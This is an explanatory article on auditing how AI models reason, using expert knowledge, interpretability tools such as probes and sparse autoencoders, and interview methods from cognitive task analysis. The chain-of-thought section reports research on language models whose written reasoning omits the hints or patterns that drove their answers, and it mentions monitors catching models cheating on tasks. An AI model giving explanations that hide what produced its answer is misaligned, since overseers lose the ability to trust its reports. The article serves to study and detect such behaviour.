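# Using expert knowledge to audit how AI models reason in law, biology and software

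## What an interpretability audit is and what experts add

An interpretability audit examines the internal activity of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to find out how the model reaches its answers, whereas ordinary testing only compares those answers with a key. This matters when people will rely on a model for cases that no test covered, because a model that is right for a bad reason may go wrong when that reason no longer leads to the correct answer. Engineers can measure what happens inside a model, but in fields such as law, medicine and molecular biology they need experts to say which considerations should have produced the answer. Much of what these experts know is tacit knowledge, which they use in practice but cannot readily put into words.

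### A right answer for a reason experts would reject

Co-folding models predict the shape of a protein together with the position of a small molecule attached to it, which makes them useful in drug design. The best known is AlphaFold 3, released in 2024. On one common benchmark, it places the small molecule within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of its true position about 81% of the time, compared with 38% for the best earlier tool.

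*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar models had learned the chemistry behind such results. The test used CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids in the protein's pocket hold ATP in place by its negatively charged tail. All four models placed ATP correctly in the natural protein, and AlphaFold 3 was accurate to within 0.2 ångströms. The researchers then replaced the eleven amino acids that touch ATP with ones of opposite character, substituting bulky ones for small ones and removing the positive charges. In a physics simulation, the probability of ATP staying bound was 0.61 for the natural protein and zero for the altered one. The models still placed ATP in the old pocket, in much the same pose, and some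 of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms.

The models' answer stayed the same after the pocket's charges and shape were destroyed, so these features, which a biochemist would use to explain ATP's position, cannot have decided it. Masters and colleagues suspect the models relied on the evolutionary information they receive along with the protein's sequence. A search program looks up related proteins, and after eleven substitutions it very likely returns the same ones, so the model receives almost the same input.

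Tests on natural proteins would not have exposed this, because a natural protein whose relatives bind ATP nearly always has a pocket that holds ATP. A model can score perfectly on them by using either family resemblance or chemistry, and only a case where the two give different answers shows which one it used. The same failure occurred in proteins other than CDK2. When Masters and colleagues altered the pockets of 285 protein complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them, more than half of the molecules that the model had placed correctly stayed where they were. Three of the four models also left the molecule in place in MEK1, a protein outside their training data. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) still treats the ATP result as a reason for caution in ranking protein designs with such models.

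Other biological models respond to what biologists consider important. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that folds proteins and writes out what they do. Blanking a protein's active site, typically a single amino acid, changed the written answer in 39% of proteins, while blanking the same number of random amino acids changed it in 4%. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the tasks are different.

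### Looking inside a model

All these models are neural networks. A network passes its input through layers, and each layer turns one set of numbers into the next. The numbers at a given layer and position are the model's activations. In a language model, a position is a word or a piece of a word, and in AlphaFold 3 it is an amino acid or a pair of them. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what the numbers mean.

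An auditor also cannot assume that a model reasons as a person would. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) collects examples of networks that do familiar tasks in unfamiliar ways. Some image models recognise elephants by their hide more than their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. One small network learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking signals into waves. Researchers understood the network's method only in retrospect.

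A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property of the input from the model's activations. The auditor records activations on many inputs for which the property is known, fits the classifier to them and tests it on new inputs. The same method can predict quantities. Feldman and Skolnick (2026), in *AlphaInterp*, recorded AlphaFold 3's activations at four points in its computation on 400 proteins and used them to predict how confident the model would be in its final structure. The activations accounted for 34% of the variation in confidence at the earliest point and 86% at the last.

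Being able to read a property from a model is limited evidence that the model uses it. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) cautions that a probe's success may reflect its own capacity to extract information that the model does not use for its task. Similarly, an official's file can contain an applicant's age even if the official never looked at it.

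A probe also finds only what the auditor thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require the auditor to choose concepts in advance. Single units in a network tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, the SAE, to reconstruct the first network's activations from a few directions in a large set. Each direction is called an SAE feature. The SAE in *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of a medical model that reads images and text, has about 16,000 features, of which about 77 are active at any one position. Someone must then examine the inputs that activate a feature to decide what it represents, and in a specialised field this takes an expert.

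To test whether the model uses what a probe or a feature picks out, the auditor performs an intervention, which means deliberately changing an activation and checking the output. Feldman and Skolnick took the activations from a protein that AlphaFold 3 had predicted almost perfectly and inserted them into its runs on proteins it had predicted badly. Its estimates of the distances between amino acids became much more certain, even though the inserted activations came from a different protein. Those activations therefore cause the model's certainty.

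The same work is relevant to the ATP case. Feldman and Skolnick replaced growing shares of each protein with damaging substitutions and found that the activations did not change drastically until somewhere between 40% and 70% of the protein had been replaced. The model is therefore insensitive to damage well before its last stage, which generates the structure. When they withheld the evolutionary relatives, the activations changed markedly at 10%. This result fits the explanation that Masters and colleagues proposed, but it concerns whole proteins, and neither team examined the activations for the ATP pocket.

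### Three questions about an explanation

An explanation of a model's answer, whether it comes from the model or from someone studying it, can be judged on its plausibility, faithfulness and expert alignment. Plausibility is whether the explanation convinces its reader. Faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what actually produced the answer. Expert alignment is the degree to which its considerations are those a domain expert would use.

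A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical model that copies its diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation is plausible, and a doctor would reason that way, but it leaves out the copying. A doctor who reviews it will approve it without learning anything about how the model would handle a patient unlike any in its training data. Conversely, "ATP goes here because this protein's relatives bind ATP" may well be a faithful account of AlphaFold 3's prediction for the altered CDK2, but no biochemist would accept it as a reason.

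Barez and colleagues set four conditions for faithfulness: negating any reasoning step would change the answer, the answer depends on the reasoning, the reasoning discloses every critical factor, and the reasoning is sound by the standards of the field. They call the four jointly necessary but concede that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately. For an audit, it is better to drop the soundness condition, because auditors want accurate reports of bad reasoning, and experts can judge separately whether the reasoning is good.

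### Why written reasoning is not a record of the computation

Many language models write out their steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought. A lawyer or a doctor could conveniently review this text, but that may not be enough to audit the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues found that 21.7% of 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from mid-2024 to mid-2025 relied on the text as an account of the model's internal computation. The share was 40% among the 35 medical papers.

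The evidence they review shows that a model's written reasoning can mislead. Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and argued for whichever option the model had picked. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues planted an answer in the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

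Comparing outputs with and without the hint is enough to catch those omissions. Other cases require examining the model's internal computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found features for rough sums ("something near 36" plus "something near 60") working alongside features that calculate. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The answer was right and the explanation was one a teacher would give, so someone reading only the text had no reason to suspect that the model had used a different method.

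Barez and colleagues say the mismatch arises because many of a network's components compute at once, often reaching the same result by several routes, while the text can describe only one route at a time. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working for the square root of 144, the model still answered 12. Most of the evidence on mechanisms comes from small models, as the paper acknowledges, and it is unclear how far it applies to larger ones.

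Zaman and Srivastava argue that tests with planted hints overstate unfaithfulness. On hard problems, a model may need to write out the steps to reach the answer, which would make the text part of the computation. Monitors that read such text have caught models cheating on their tasks. Barez and colleagues accept that chain-of-thought is useful for monitoring and want researchers to test its faithfulness task by task. The rates above also come from models of 2025 and earlier, so they are weak evidence of how often the models of late 2026 leave things out. The case for an audit holds even if the rate is low, because the text can differ from the computation without showing it, as in the addition example. An auditor can still use written reasoning to form hypotheses and test them on the model's internals.

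### The audit as a chain

An expert-informed audit has five steps. First, the auditor chooses a decision that the model makes. Second, the auditor elicits the cues that experts use to make that decision. A cue is a fact or pattern in a case that leads an expert to a judgment. Third, the auditor uses these cues to write scenarios, which are constructed cases with an expected answer and expected reasons. Fourth, the auditor measures the model's internals on the scenarios, and fifth, judges whether what the model used is acceptable. A mistake at any step carries through to this final judgment. For CDK2, the decision is where ATP sits, the cues are charge and shape, and the scenarios are the natural and altered pockets. At the fourth step, Masters and colleagues measured only the model's output.

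An auditor who misidentifies the decision a model is making will spend the rest of the audit on the wrong question. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict who wins claims in the UK Employment Tribunal. The best model scored 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, against about 0.51 for two legal experts who saw the same case summaries. But the summaries came from judgments written after the tribunal had decided, and phrases such as "claimant failed to" reveal the outcome. A model restricted to 200 such phrases still scored 0.56. The models were therefore partly detecting outcomes already revealed in the text, not forecasting them. The size of this effect is uncertain, because masking the 200 phrases lowered the full model's score by less than 0.02.

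If the experts never mention a cue, every later step of the audit will omit it. The audit can then pass a model that depends on that cue, or attribute the model's success to a listed cue that correlates with it. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial safeguard, a method that reports how much of the variation in a layer's activations the listed concepts leave unexplained. A large unexplained share may mean that the list is incomplete, or that the model encodes listed concepts in a form the method cannot detect.

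Scenarios fail when the expected answer is wrong or when too much changes at once. In a milder version of the CDK2 test, Masters and colleagues replaced the same eleven amino acids with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains from the pocket. In the simulation, ATP stayed bound with a probability of 0.42, higher than one might expect, so a model that leaves it in place has not clearly erred. The harsher version has a clear expected answer, but it changes charge and shape together, so an auditor cannot tell which of them the model ignores. To find out, the auditor needs a contrastive pair, two scenarios that differ in only one cue.

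The usual danger in the measuring step is a false alarm. Rane and colleagues took a skin-cancer classifier that had never seen a certain microscope artefact in training, and so could not have learned to rely on it, and audited it on images in which the artefact often accompanied melanoma. A probe assigned the artefact up to 12% of the total importance, and this share rose as the correlation between artefact and melanoma in the audit images increased. Their own method assigned it less than 1%. An auditor using only the probe would have wrongly concluded that the model relied on the artefact.

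The last link depends on who judges. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, split the activations of a model that predicts death after discharge from intensive care into SAE features, and suppressed those that reflected templates and boilerplate instead of the patient's condition. A language model chose those features. If it misclassifies a real clinical sign as boilerplate, the procedure removes good evidence and counts the removal as an improvement. Human experts are not a perfect standard either. In the tribunal study, a law professor and a doctoral candidate independently judged whether each of 30 phrases revealed the outcome, and agreed on 73% of them. The language model that had drawn up the list of 200 phrases agreed with the professor on 53%.

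Searches of the preprint literature up to December 2026 found no audit that covers the whole process, from structured interviews with experts to tests of a model's internals. The searches would have missed work that appeared only in journals or inside companies. Each of the published studies covers part of the process. Watson and colleagues had legal experts mark the claims whose summaries revealed the outcome and check a sample of the language model's phrases, but they inspected the weights of a simple phrase-counting model, which has no layers of activations to read. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to a medical search model and thanks five clinicians for reviewing the interpretations, a step that comes after the features have been extracted. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a pipeline in which experts query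 and correct a model through its internals, and describes it as "not a finished system".

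## Why experts cannot simply write down what they know

An auditor who asks experts for their cues is repeating what AI researchers tried on a large scale in the 1970s and 1980s to build expert systems. These programs perform a specialist's task by applying rules obtained from specialists. The experts left a lot out of those rules for several unrelated reasons, each of which would damage an audit in a different way.

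### Interviews as a bottleneck

The people who built these programs called themselves knowledge engineers. They interviewed a specialist, wrote the answers as if-then rules, ran the program on some cases and took its mistakes back to the specialist. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, listed acquiring knowledge among the important problems in this work, along with representing it and using it to explain a line of reasoning. Engineers could reuse the software that applied the rules, but each new field needed new interviews, and researchers came to call acquiring knowledge the bottleneck. In the late 1980s, *The problem of knowledge elicitation*, an editorial in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, called the bottleneck an "early slogan" that had set many researchers to work on interview methods. The editorial said it was very unclear whether industry used their results.

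The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say which features they recognised. Polanyi's remark does not identify which parts of their knowledge experts will leave out when interviewed. The best-documented case of such omissions is a medical program called MYCIN.

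### What MYCIN's rules left out

MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing a serious infection and which drugs to give. It worked backwards from its goal. To identify the organism, it took every rule with a conclusion about organisms and tried to establish whether its conditions were met, asking the doctor questions along the way. If the doctor typed WHY, it displayed the rule that had prompted the question.

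MYCIN performed well, and William Clancey, a computer scientist on the project, built a second program, GUIDON, to teach medical students from the same rules. Since the rules came from experts, the team expected students to find them understandable. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes how this failed. One of the rules, slightly reworded, has five conditions:

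- the patient has meningitis that needs treatment;
- the only evidence so far is circumstantial;
- the meningitis is bacterial;
- the patient is older than 17;
- the patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, the cause may be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (with a weight of 0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

The conditions look alike, but only alcoholism is evidence about which bacterium is responsible. The age condition stops the program from asking whether a child drinks, based on the social assumption that children don't. The other three describe when the rule applies, and their order contains a diagnostic plan. MYCIN established that the patient had meningitis before it considered whether it was bacterial, because the rule's author had put the conditions in that order. The rule does not mark these differences, so GUIDON could not explain them.

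The rule also omits why alcoholism matters, which Clancey explained. *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat. Alcoholics are prone to breathing in their own secretions, which carry the bacterium to the lungs, and from there it can travel through the blood to the membranes around the brain. Alcoholism also weakens the body's defences. The numerical weights in such rules are ambiguous too, because they combine how likely a cause is with how important it is to consider when choosing treatment.

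Finally, the rules contain no strategy for deciding what to ask next. A doctor chooses questions to test a hypothesis, but MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. The alcoholism rule is number 535 and a similar rule about steroids is number 543, so the program considered drinking before steroids, and a student would have found no medical reason for that order.

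Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt the rules as a new program, NEOMYCIN, which covered diseases that a doctor might confuse with meningitis and kept the procedure for diagnosis separate from the medical facts (Clancey, 1986). The procedure included instructions such as looking into unusual causes of the disease it was considering. The rebuilding took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the rules. They could evidently supply much of what was missing when asked about a particular condition in a particular rule.

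### Five causes of the gaps

Automated skill is the cause closest to what Polanyi described. When the team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that Clancey concluded they were not reporting steps they had consciously taken. An expert does not need to go through the intermediate steps because they are the same in nearly every ordinary case.

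Watching the expert doesn't solve this. *Modeling Expertise*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, describes a technician who sees a flashing light, a dial reading "off" and a warning tone, and then takes three actions. An observer can't tell whether the technician responded to each sign separately or recognised the three together as a known fault with a standard repair. Having the expert think aloud helps only partly. In the chapter's example, Schoenfeld taught mathematics by solving problems aloud. He tried a simple equation, looked at its roots, said he saw nothing there that would generalise, and moved on. His students heard the strategy of trying simple cases, but not how he knew that these roots were uninteresting.

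When an expert cannot answer, the interviewer knows something is missing, but an explanation invented after the fact is harder to notice. In the classic demonstration, reported in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing their own reasoning. The language models that followed the position of the correct option, and then argued for it on other grounds, behaved similarly. The shoppers had no special skill and nothing at stake, so the experiment cannot show how often experts do the same.

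In a milder case from medicine, students learned to think of bacteria as eating glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists later discredited the explanation, but the sign is still useful. An expert can therefore give an interviewer a useful sign and a false reason for it. Looking back on MYCIN in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) no longer regarded the justification of a rule as an objective record of why it is correct. He wrote that any number of rationalisations are possible, depending on the circumstances in which people use the rule.

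Sometimes experts know what they do but give the textbook answer anyway. *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* gives several examples from D'Agapeyeff's work at Expertech, a British company that sold software for building such systems. At one financial institution, the law reduced the formalities for estates worth less than £5,000. An expert there would treat an estate of £5,200 the same way, because the bank already had safeguards up to the limit. General practitioners with a full waiting room seem to reach a diagnosis quickly and then check that it fits the symptoms. Theory does not recommend this approach, and D'Agapeyeff suspected that most experts use it but are reluctant to admit it. Choosing the wrong expert can also produce textbook answers. Managers often propose someone from head office, who may not know the tricks that people on the job rely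 on.

A rule that honestly describes practice can also fail in an unusual case. One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor may still prescribe it if an infection threatens the child's life, but someone who knows only the rule cannot tell when to break it. Other exceptions are impossible to foresee. *Coccidioides* meningitis once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not visited the San Joaquin Valley, where it is normally caught, because freak winds had carried the organism to them. A doctor who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of this, but no one would have thought to mention it in an interview beforehand. Later legal programs such as HYPO and CATO compared cases instead of relying on general rules alone.

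Some of the loss comes from the interviewer's framing. MYCIN's format let an author connect a finding to a conclusion but not state what kind of connection it was. Doctors call a low white blood cell count "leukopenia" and think of it as one way in which a patient's defences can be weak, but the rules omit this concept and go straight from a number to a list of bacteria. The knowledge engineers were constructing new models of medicine together with the doctors, although Clancey wrote in 1993 that the team had seen them as priests who receive the word from experts and pass it down without adding anything. An interviewer's questions also limit the answers. D'Agapeyeff recalls a project in its last stages when a chance remark revealed "blue widgets", which the engineer had never heard of.

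### How much experts leave out

Writers on training often state that experts omit about 70% of what they do when they describe their work. Yates, Feldon and Clark (2011), in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills for research*, wrote that experts describing a complex task leave out about 70% of their decisions. Their text describes a training workshop and cites no study for the number. Clark, Pugh, Yates and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, gave as a reason for their work on surgical teaching that research in several fields had found experts often left out judgments and decisions.

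The measurement that best fits the figure appeared later still, so it can support the figure but cannot be its source. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) is about cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open an airway through the front of the neck. Researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching it and compared the transcripts with a "gold standard" list of 46 steps.

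| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average number omitted | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

The familiar 70% figure holds for knowledge and decisions, but the share was about half for actions and about 60% for all 46 steps together. The decision figure is based on only three experts and five decisions, so if one expert had mentioned one more decision, the average would have moved by almost seven percentage points.

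The researchers then interviewed the same three experts using cognitive task analysis (CTA), a family of interview and observation methods for finding the cues, decisions and strategies behind skilled work. The experts described 44% of the steps without prompting and 66% after the interviewer prompted them.

These percentages depend on the completeness of the list, which the researchers compiled with the help of CTA interviews with three more surgeons. If none of the surgeons mentioned a step, the list lacks it and the true omission rate is higher. But surgeons may operate differently, and a listed step that one of them never takes would still count as an omission. That could explain part of the third that remained missing after prompting. Using transcripts may also inflate the count for actions, since a teacher can demonstrate a movement without describing it. This is less of a concern for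 decisions, which are harder to demonstrate and were omitted most often.

The evidence that recovering the missing steps improves teaching is also less certain than it looks. Studies regularly find that students learn more from lessons based on cognitive task analysis (CTA) than from experts' unaided explanations. But Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, point out that earlier studies changed the design of the lessons as well as the source of their content, so either change could explain the result. There is good evidence that experts omit a substantial part of what they know, but the 70% figure comes from three surgeons, and the evidence for any particular percentage in other fields, such as law or software, is weak.

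### The case against the bottleneck

D'Agapeyeff thought researchers had exaggerated the difficulty of eliciting knowledge from experts. He said it can be fairly simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, "depending on the expert and the expertise". He drew on experience with some 2,000 knowledge bases, or stored sets of rules. A Finnish bank used about 3,000 rules to support decisions on farm loans. In an early experiment, 18 general practitioners spent a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four routine conditions, and found they could agree on draft rules. D'Agapeyeff also disagreed that experts are inarticulate and easily bored, and wrote that a willing expert with adequate prompting will exhaust any knowledge engineer. In 1988, Cullen and Bryman also questioned the common view that acquiring knowledge is the main obstacle to building expert systems.

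His method relied on the program's errors. The engineer drafted some rules and ran them while the expert watched. When the program got a new combination of facts wrong, the expert would often state, apparently without thinking, a rule involving factors the engineer had never heard of. This largely agrees with the surgical study, since in both cases experts could express much more once someone prompted them. D'Agapeyeff considered unprompted interviews a dubious way to collect rules.

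D'Agapeyeff called his evidence mainly anecdotal, and he had a commercial interest in the conclusion. His customers could also choose small tasks and revise a project when the knowledge turned out to be too intangible. An auditor has less freedom, because they must examine whichever decision the model makes. An audit also needs more complete knowledge than a loan program does. A loan program can be useful with only part of an expert's knowledge, and d'Agapeyeff conceded that what his company had elicited was inferior in quality and quantity to what a single expert holds. An audit that compares a model's reasons with a list of acceptable ones can go wrong because of a single missing item.

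### What each failure would do to an audit

Suppose an auditor checks a model that predicts the cause of meningitis against a list of acceptable cues taken from interviews with doctors. If the doctors use a cue so automatically that they fail to mention it, a model that uses it properly will seem to rely on something irrelevant. The auditor may then report a fault that does not exist.

Invented explanations instead add items that do not belong. An auditor who believed that bacteria eat glucose might search the model's activations for that mechanism, fail to find it, and mark the model down for lacking a false belief. A language model trained on the same textbooks could repeat the explanation and pass the audit. Agreement between an expert's stated reason and a model's is therefore weak evidence when both could have learned it from the same source.

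Textbook answers make the expected results of scenarios unreliable, especially near a threshold. If the answer key were the law on small estates, a model trained on the bank's real decisions would fail at £5,200 and a model trained on the manual would pass. The auditor would have measured which source each model had learned from, but might report it as a difference in the quality of reasoning. Whether the bank's practice is good is a separate question.

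Rules that fail on unusual cases are especially risky for auditors, who deliberately look for such cases, like the altered pocket in CDK2. An auditor might write a contrastive pair about a seven-year-old and a nine-year-old, both with a life-threatening infection, and expect the model to advise against tetracycline only for the younger child. But a model that recommended the drug for both could be reasoning as a good doctor would. Before relying on an expected answer, the auditor should ask the experts about that exact case instead of deriving the answer from their general rule.

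How the interviewer frames a rule affects what the auditor looks for inside the model. An auditor who took the alcoholism rule as a flat list of five cues might train five probes and expect each cue to influence the predicted bacterium. If the model had correctly learned to treat age only as a reason to ask about drinking, the auditor would mistakenly count age as a missing cue.

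## Choosing experts and interviewing them about real cases

Experts can state much more when someone prompts them, so the interviewer's questions matter a great deal. In the best-known methods, the interviewer asks about particular cases before general rules. To use these methods, an auditor must first pick a decision worth studying and find people who make it well.

### Which decision to study

A decision suits an audit if people make it often, mistakes have serious consequences and someone later learns whether it was right. Frequent decisions provide many past cases, and known outcomes let the auditor check both the experts and the scenarios' expected answers. Shadbolt points out in *Eliciting Expertise* that when many people share a task, each may handle only one part of it and never learn whether their judgments were correct. "Is this change to the program safe to release?" is therefore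 a better choice than "Is this program well designed?", because one reviewer can answer it and a fault may appear within weeks.

The decision must also require judgment. In workshops that Militello, Hutton and colleagues ran on interviewing experts, trainees who chose to practise on almost wholly procedural tasks struggled to apply the methods (*Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, 1997).

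Auditors who choose a common decision can still ask experts about rare instances of it. Most doctors can diagnose most patients. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, argue that expertise often shows only on rare problems, where specialists use cues that the usual descriptions of a task leave out. Rare problems are also useful to an auditor because they are where a textbook cue and an expert's cue are most likely to lead to different answers, much as the altered CDK2 pocket separated chemistry from family resemblance.

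### Telling experts from senior staff

Organisations tend to measure expertise by rank or years of service, but Klein and MacGregor warn that neither matches performance as closely as one would like. People can win promotion through office politics, and a skilled junior may never have had a chance to show their ability. The best people are also often too busy for long interviews, and those who dislike talking may decline.

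Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, borrows a scale from the medieval craft guilds. A journeyman is a reliable worker who can do a day's labour unsupervised, and may stay at that level for life. An expert makes unusually accurate judgments and can also deal with certain rare or tough cases. To place people on the scale, Hoffman recommends combining at least two of career history, measured performance and colleagues' opinions. For code reviewers, an auditor could count the faults each person caught or missed, ask the team whom they consult about difficult changes, and approach those who do well on both measures.

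The experts must also do the same job. Militello and colleagues asked two instructors in naval electronic warfare, which involves judging threats from electronic signals, to rate proposed changes to a training manual. They agreed on the importance of only 34% of the changes. The instructors had served on different types of ship and taught different courses. Pooling their answers would have given an auditor a list of cues that described neither job.

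### How many people to interview

Militello and colleagues generally recommend three to five experts. As a rough estimate, if each expert independently leaves out a given item with probability *q*, then all *n* experts leave it out with probability *q*ⁿ. In interviews about the airway operation, surgeons left out 56% of the steps before prompting and 34% after it. Without prompting, three experts would all miss a given step 18% of the time, and five would miss it 6% of the time. With prompting, those figures fall to 4% and 0.5%, so three prompted experts would miss fewer steps than five unprompted ones.

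The real figures are probably worse, because experts' omissions are not independent. Experts who trained in the same way tend to do the same steps without thinking, and a cue that none of them consciously notices will be missing from the tenth interview as well as the first. An auditor can reasonably stop when two interviews in a row add no new cues, but this only shows that the method has stopped finding new cues with this kind of expert. Before treating the list as complete, it is worth trying a different method or interviewing someone who learned the job elsewhere.

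Interviewers need to prepare as well. Hoffman advises reading the field's manuals and reports first, since asking a specialist in aerial photographs "What is limestone?" wastes their time. Preparation also prevents errors. Militello's novice interviewers produced some material on electronic warfare that was wrong only in its wording, and the naval experts who marked it could tell what the interviewers had meant.

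### The critical decision method

Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s by interviewing fire commanders. The commanders rarely reported comparing options. They recognised a situation as a familiar type, which gave them a goal, some things to watch and a usual response. If there was time, they imagined carrying out the response and considered another only if the first seemed likely to fail. One commander who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass thought of the standard harness and realised it would not work. The commander then rejected a second piece of equipment and settled on a ladder belt, without comparing the three.

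If experts often decide without comparing options, asking them "Why did you choose this over the alternatives?" may lead them to invent an explanation, as the shoppers who chose stockings by position did. Interviewers using the critical decision method instead ask what the expert saw and when.

**Choosing the incident.** The interviewer asks for a case from the expert's own experience in which someone less skilled might have failed. Klein and MacGregor usually look for one from the previous three months, and they value mistakes because these show how the expert was using knowledge. They had the impression that people remember vivid incidents well even after a year or more, but they didn't measure this.

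When experts choose the cases, they pick memorable ones, which may not be representative. Experts in busy jobs can also merge several incidents into one. Shadbolt describes experts who tell a fluent story but become confused when asked for the order of events. An auditor can reduce both problems where records exist, as they do for code changes and court cases, by drawing cases from the files and keeping the file open during the interview.

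**Hearing the story and building the timeline.** The expert tells the story from beginning to end with as few interruptions as possible. The interviewer then goes back through it to establish the order and duration of events, marking the moments when someone could have acted differently (the decision points) and noting what the expert knew at each one.

This note matters for an audit because an expert who knows how a case ended may mention facts that emerged only later. A scenario that includes those facts would reveal the answer, as the tribunal summaries did.

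On the next pass, called deepening, the interviewer asks about each decision point in turn. Shadbolt's list of probe questions begins with the senses ("What were you seeing, hearing, smelling?") and goes on to goals, sources of information and similar past cases. The past cases can reveal a cause the expert has not stated. One fire commander ordered a crowd to move back after remembering a billboard that fell into the street when its supports burned away. The cue to record is the burning supports, since they would matter just as much under a water tank.

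The interviewer also looks for moments when the expert's understanding changed. For example, a fire commander might stop trying to put out a fire and start evacuating the building after learning how far the fire has spread. These moments are especially useful to an auditor because they link a change in the decision to a particular piece of information.

On the last pass, the interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as whether the expert would have done the same if a key feature of the case had been different, and what a novice would have done. The answers are well suited to building contrastive pairs, but they are predictions about cases the expert did not face, so it is safer to write down the altered case and show it to a second expert who does not know what the first one said.

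A session takes about two hours, and one product is an inventory of critical cues. Klein's team compiled one from paramedics who could recognise heart attack victims before the standard symptoms appeared, and based a training video on it. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* covers the use of the same method with programmers expert at debugging complex systems, which is close to what an audit of a code model would need.

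The method works least well for the cues that experts use most automatically. Klein and MacGregor concede that cues were particularly hard to obtain when commanders had recognised a situation at once, and easier when they had taken time to think.

### Applied cognitive task analysis

Interviewing of this kind takes long practice to do well, and the US Navy wanted a method its course designers could learn quickly. Militello and colleagues produced applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA), which has three shorter interviews and a table for the results.

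The task diagram comes first. The expert divides the task into three to six steps and says which of them need the most skill. The limit on steps keeps the conversation from becoming too detailed, and the interviewer spends the remaining time on the difficult steps.

In the knowledge audit, the interviewer goes through aspects of expertise that research has identified, such as noticing what others miss, spotting anomalies, improvising and distrusting equipment. For each one, the expert gives a real example, and the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the expert used and why a novice would find it hard. One fire commander described searching an office building after an explosion by going first to where people were likely to be, whereas novices learn to start at the source of the blast and work outwards. In another example, experienced firefighters and their partners stop and hold their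 breath when listening for victims in smoke, because novices can mistake their own breathing for someone else's.

Questions like these can bring out knowledge that no manual would contain. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who judged fog by counting how many floors of the buildings in the city centre she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch. A forecasting model doesn't have that view as an input, so an auditor who listed "visible floors" as a cue would have to work out what the forecaster was measuring, probably the depth of the fog, and look for that in the model.

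In the simulation interview, the expert works through a challenging case that the interviewer has prepared. For each major event, the interviewer asks what the expert would do, what they think is happening, which cues led them to think so and what mistakes an inexperienced person might make. Militello and colleagues found, to their surprise, that realism mattered little and a case on paper was enough. Giving the same case to several experts shows where more than one response is acceptable, which an auditor must know before marking a model's answer wrong.

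It is hard to write a good case without understanding the task. Militello and colleagues advise borrowing an existing training exercise. An auditor who has none could use the critical decision method to interview one expert about a past incident, then write up that incident as a case for the other experts.

### How a rule becomes a cue

In this invented exchange, an auditor asks a code reviewer how she decides whether a change is safe. "I check that it handles errors and that it has tests," she says. The auditor asks for a recent change that she rejected but a junior colleague might have approved. She remembers one that made an online shop's program retry failed payments. It handled errors and had tests, so she would have approved it if she had followed only the rule she described.

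"What did you notice first?" the auditor asks. "The code was repeating the charge. If the connection drops, you can't tell whether the bank took the money." The auditor asks what would have made the change acceptable. "Each payment needed an ID, so the bank could recognize a repeat and ignore it." The auditor then asks why a colleague might have missed the problem. "All the tests passed. The fake bank we test with either takes the money or refuses, so we never test what happens when the bank takes the money but doesn't reply."

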